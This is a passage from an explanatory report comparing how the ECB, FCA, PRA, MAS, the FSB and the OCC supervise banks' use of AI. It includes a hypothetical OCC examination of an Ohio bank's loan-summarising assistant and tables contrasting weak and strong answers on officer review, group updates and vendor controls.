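Machado calls the ECB's approach technology-neutral, meaning it supervises how banks use a technology and how this affects their risks. After its annual review of each bank, the ECB can order improvements or require more capital. Its priorities for 2026 to 2028 include a closer look at generative AI, which Machado said could lead to supervisory action.

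National authorities, not the ECB, will enforce the AI Act. For high-risk systems in finance, these will normally be the national financial supervisors. They must pass on to the ECB any findings relevant to a bank's soundness. A wrongly refused application could therefore concern the national authority because of the applicant's rights and the ECB because it reveals a bad model.

### British examples of good and poor practice

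The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a note republished by LawFuel, identifies three main subjects: customers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The examples on customers centre on the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

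FOW (2026) reported that Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said in June that the publication needed to reflect the latest practice. At the time, the FCA was talking to firms about governance, model testing, explainability and results for customers.

O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported that the FCA was also concerned that firms could come to depend too much on vendors. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA considers that senior managers remain accountable for outsourced systems. The law firm adds that the FCA sees data quality as part of how a firm treats its customers, and that firms risk enforcement if they use data that are outdated, unrepresentative or poorly understood. A British bank that used the Dutch group's income model could face enforcement on all three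 grounds.

Lawyers drew different conclusions from the October publication. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that some expected supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms. Latham & Watkins likewise expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show evidence. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). These views are compatible, because a firm can expect enforcement without knowing what is required.

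The FCA also examines some systems while firms are still trying them out. In its AI Live Testing programme, firms test AI in real markets with the regulator's support. Most of the 67 responses to the FCA's consultation on the idea were strongly supportive, according to Freshfields. Respondents thought it would help connect general principles with practice. The programme gives supervisors evidence that a policy document would not, but only about the firms that volunteer.

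A British bank must also satisfy a second regulator, the PRA. Since May 2024, the PRA has applied principles on model risk to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Bank of England is considering whether guidance specific to AI would be useful, according to Latham & Watkins' *10 Key Focus Areas for UK Regulated Financial Services Firms in 2026*. Addleshaw Goddard considers coordination between the two regulators to be improving but incomplete.

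### Singapore's guidelines and the FSB's twelve practices

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 for all the financial institutions it regulates. Boards and senior managers would have to oversee AI risk, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses. The firm would rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. That rating would determine how strong its controls had to be on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, third parties, testing, monitoring and changes.

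It is useful to rate reliance separately from a tool's complexity and the damage its errors could do. Two banks might use the same summariser, which is equally complex at both and would do the same damage if it missed a guarantee. If officers at one bank still read every file but officers at the other have stopped, the second bank needs stronger controls.

MAS proposed to give firms a year to adapt after it issued the final guidelines. Breaching MAS guidelines generally does not carry penalties, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines therefore have more force than the OCC's framework and less than a European regulation.

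The FSB wrote its twelve sound practices for firms, but they also give supervisors in different countries a common list. Four concern the organisation: the board's direction of AI, clear responsibilities, a risk management framework, and the ability to learn and adapt. Six concern individual uses of AI: the first risk assessment, the choice of model, data, explainability, performance, and human oversight. The last two concern cyber risk and third parties.

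The final version of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) sound practices, from October 2026, still has twelve practices (Hodge, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 ‘sound practices’*, 2026). In its June draft, the FSB called the practices a menu, to be applied in proportion to a firm's size and the importance of each use. It did not want to create an international standard, and it warned that following the practices would not excuse a firm from local law. An examiner can use the list to find gaps, but needs some other authority to order a bank to close them.

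### General principles or specific requirements

The FCA and the OCC mostly apply existing principles with judgement. The EU has written specific duties for high-risk AI into law. Singapore's proposal is somewhere in between, since it names many controls but lets firms scale them.

The case for principles starts with the rules that already exist. In Britain, the rules on senior managers, model risk, outsourcing and operational resilience all apply to AI. A separate AI rulebook would overlap with them and would need a definition of AI that soon became outdated. When British regulators asked for views on this, respondents said that neither a regulatory definition nor specific obligations would help, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*. They preferred guidance and examples that regulators updated often. (Many respondents were firms that would have had to follow the obligations.)

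Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB, argues that the 2011 American guidance survived for fifteen years because it was based on principles. The guidance that replaced it excludes "generative" and "agentic" AI by name, and regulators will have to reinterpret that exclusion as the technology changes.

Supporters of written requirements reply that principles leave firms unsure what is required of them. Latham & Watkins reports that firms welcomed the FCA's promise of no AI-specific rules but struggled to apply existing rules to new situations. Examiners can also read the same principle differently, so similar banks may get different answers. Written requirements give banks more leverage over vendors, too.

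The House of Commons Treasury Committee made a version of this argument in January 2026. It criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened, which it thought exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on it. The MPs complained mainly that firms could not tell what the existing rules required, and they did not ask for a British copy of the AI Act. Rundle makes the same complaint about the examples the FCA has since published.

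The EU postponed its duties for credit scoring to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that firms need in order to comply weren't ready. The OCC, by contrast, gave examiners a text on generative AI and agents less than seven months after the April guidance, and it can revise that text at any time. It could move quickly partly because its framework isn't binding, so a bank can ignore all sixteen components without breaking a rule.

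The difference is also smaller than it looks. The AI Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", which leaves a supervisor plenty of judgement.

Certavixx proposes a compromise that adds a few fixed limits nothing can offset, out of concern that a menu lets firms treat strength in one area as making up for weakness in another. No system should have unrestricted access to customers' money or unlimited use of software tools, and every system should have a tamper-proof record of its actions and a tested emergency stop. These limits make good rules because examiners need little judgement to apply them. An examiner can easily see, for example, that a bank has never tested its emergency stop. The number of loan files an officer can review in a day depends much more on the bank, so a fixed number would be wrong for most of them.

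### Policies and minutes, or records of decisions

A bank can show an examiner an AI policy, training certificates and the minutes of a committee that approved the assistant, but none of these establishes whether an officer checked the summary of a particular loan on 12 March. Certavixx's main criticism of the FSB's draft is that it describes controls without explaining how anyone could verify that they worked. Certavixx is a vendor and may gain if supervisors demand continuous electronic evidence, so its proposals deserve some caution. The criticism is sound, though, and auditors have distinguished between the design and operation of controls for decades. A "Type 1" report on a service provider covers whether its controls were suitably designed on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they operated over a period of months.

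Policies and minutes are still necessary because they show what the board knew, who accepted a risk and why, and what staff were supposed to do. Without a written rule that officers must open the original file, an examiner can't tell whether an officer who didn't open it did anything wrong. A small bank can also produce minutes cheaply, without new software. Detailed records cost more and contain a lot of personal data, which European law does not let a bank keep indefinitely.

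Records of decisions, however, are much better evidence of how a system treats customers. In 2019, customers complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs Bank, gave women lower credit limits than men. The bank's fair lending policy could not have shown whether they were right. New York's Department of Financial Services examined underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination, although it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

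A useful record for the Ohio bank's assistant would contain the model's version, the documents it read, the summary, whether the officer opened the originals, the decision and the reason for it. An examiner can then review a random sample of cases. If officers skip a required check in 5% of cases, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.95^60). Reviewing that sample takes a few days and is far more informative than rereading the policy.

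A record can show that a control operated without showing that it worked. An officer may spend eight minutes on a file and miss a guarantee in it, and the log would show nothing wrong. An examiner should therefore also ask for the results of any tests that used deliberately planted errors.

Certavixx also proposes that banks reassess a system after certain events instead of on fixed dates. A bank would do so when the vendor changed the model, when the system gained new tools or permissions, when its customers changed, or after an incident at a shared provider. This seems right for language models. An annual review in January would not catch a bad update released in February, and it wastes effort if nothing has changed. Where one AI system monitors another, Certavixx recommends that the two be independent, because a monitor built on the same model may have the same blind spots.

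EU law goes furthest in requiring records. Once the high-risk duties apply, credit-scoring systems will have to log events automatically, and deployers will have to keep those logs for at least six months. That is a short time for a loan, since a borrower may default in the third year. Banks have to keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, which will often mean keeping them longer.

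American and British supervisors are moving in the same direction, but with less compulsion. The OCC lists evidence that controls still work as its sixth pillar. TLT, writing about the FCA's Mills Review, advises firms to make systems auditable from the start because this is harder to do later.

### A hypothetical examination of the Ohio bank

Suppose an OCC examiner spends two weeks examining the Ohio bank's loan assistant, which the Dutch parent built on a commercial language model. Before arriving, she asks for the inventory entry, the contract with the parent, the latest test results and a list of all small-business loans approved since the last model update. She chooses 60 of these loans herself, because a bank that picks its own sample tends to pick good loans.

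She starts with the loan officers:

| Question about reviewers | Weak answer | Strong answer | Likely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must officers check before relying on a summary? | "They use professional judgement." | "They open the pages on debts and guarantees, and the system logs it." | Compare the rule with the log for the 60 loans |
| How many of the assistant's errors do they catch? | "An officer approves every loan, so nothing gets through." | "They caught 20 of 50 planted omissions, so we added a separate search for guarantees." | Read the 50 files and ask for a new test with the search in place |
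| How much time do they have? | "Enough." | "We cap files per officer, and we compare overrides in the morning and late afternoon." | Interview officers without their managers |

In the strong answer to the second question, the bank reports catching only 40% of omissions. That rate is poor, but the bank discovered it and responded, while the bank with the weak answer may have the same rate without knowing it.

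Suppose 40% of small-business files contain a guarantee and the assistant misses 30% of those. In a sample of 60 files, about 24 would have a guarantee and the assistant would have missed about seven. If officers catch 40% of the assistant's misses, they would have noticed about three. The examiner, reading the original documents, would find about four loans that the bank approved without knowing about a guarantee. If the log also shows that officers opened the originals for only 21 of the 60 loans, a bank whose policy requires them to do so every time would find it hard to dispute that finding.

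She then turns to the parent company:

| Question about the group | Weak answer | Strong answer | Likely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in this bank can switch the assistant off? | "Amsterdam runs it. We'd send them a request." | "The head of lending operations or her deputy. In our last drill it took 12 minutes." | Ask the deputy to do it in a test system |
| What has the bank tested on its own loans? | "The group validated it on 5,000 files." | "Our risk staff chose 400 Ohio files. Here are the results by type of loan." | Check that the tested version is the one in use |
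| When did the bank last delay a group update? | "We've never needed to." | "In June we kept the old version for three weeks because the new one missed guarantees." | Read the emails between Ohio and Amsterdam |

The Ohio bank may be right that it has never needed to refuse an update. The examiner can check by asking what would have led the bank to refuse one, and whether it tested any update closely enough to find such a problem. If the bank only learned about updates after they went live, it had no chance to refuse them. The examiner has no direct authority over the staff in Amsterdam, but she can require the bank to produce the records it relies on, and she can contact the ECB.

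The remaining questions concern the company that supplies the language model:

| Question about the vendor | Weak answer | Strong answer | Likely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is running today, and who approved it? | "The latest one." | "The version dated 3 August. Our head of model risk approved it on 20 August." | Look for other versions in the gateway's log |
| What can the assistant read? | "The vendor has a security certificate." | "Only the applicant's loan file. We tried to get other records out of it and failed." | Try again with requests the bank hasn't prepared for |
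| Which other companies does the service depend on? | "That's confidential." | "These four. The contract requires notice before the vendor replaces one." | Ask what the bank did after the last notice |
| What happens if someone compromises the vendor tonight? | "A company that size has excellent security." | "Officers read files by hand for two days, then we switch to a second model that we tried for a week in May." | Ask what broke during that week |

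Bank staff can rehearse some strong answers, so in most follow-up questions supervisors ask the bank to demonstrate something. They will discover within minutes if a deputy has never used the off switch. A nervous manager may also give a vague answer about a control that works well. In both cases, supervisors should give the log and the files more weight than the interview.

The examiner's options for responding to a bad result are less certain. The OCC's framework sets no requirements, so she can't criticise the bank for departing from it. She would have to connect the problem to a law or to the bank's safety and soundness. If the bank makes 3,000 small-business loans a quarter, averaging $150,000, and four in 60 have an unseen guarantee, the problem affects about 200 loans worth $30 million, most of which borrowers will repay anyway. For a bank with $40 billion in assets, that is less than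 0.1% of assets.

In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to reserve formal supervisory criticism mostly for breaches of law and for practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. Under that test, the examiner might only be able to make an informal suggestion, even though the control plainly doesn't work. The proposal reasonably aims to stop examiners from filling reports with minor complaints about paperwork. But a failed control on a small portfolio is a warning that comes while little money is at stake, and the bank may next use the same assistant for much larger loans.

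In Portugal, an ECB team could act on some of these answers without showing any financial loss. If lending depends on the assistant and the contract with Amsterdam gives the bank no audit rights, the contract breaches DORA. In Britain, the FCA would want to know which senior manager was responsible for the assistant and what that person did after learning about the missed guarantees. It would also ask whether customers had taken on loans they couldn't afford.

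The four loans in Ohio should also interest the ECB, as the group's home supervisor. If the whole group received the same version of the assistant from Amsterdam, the ECB has good reason to pull 60 files in Lisbon as well.
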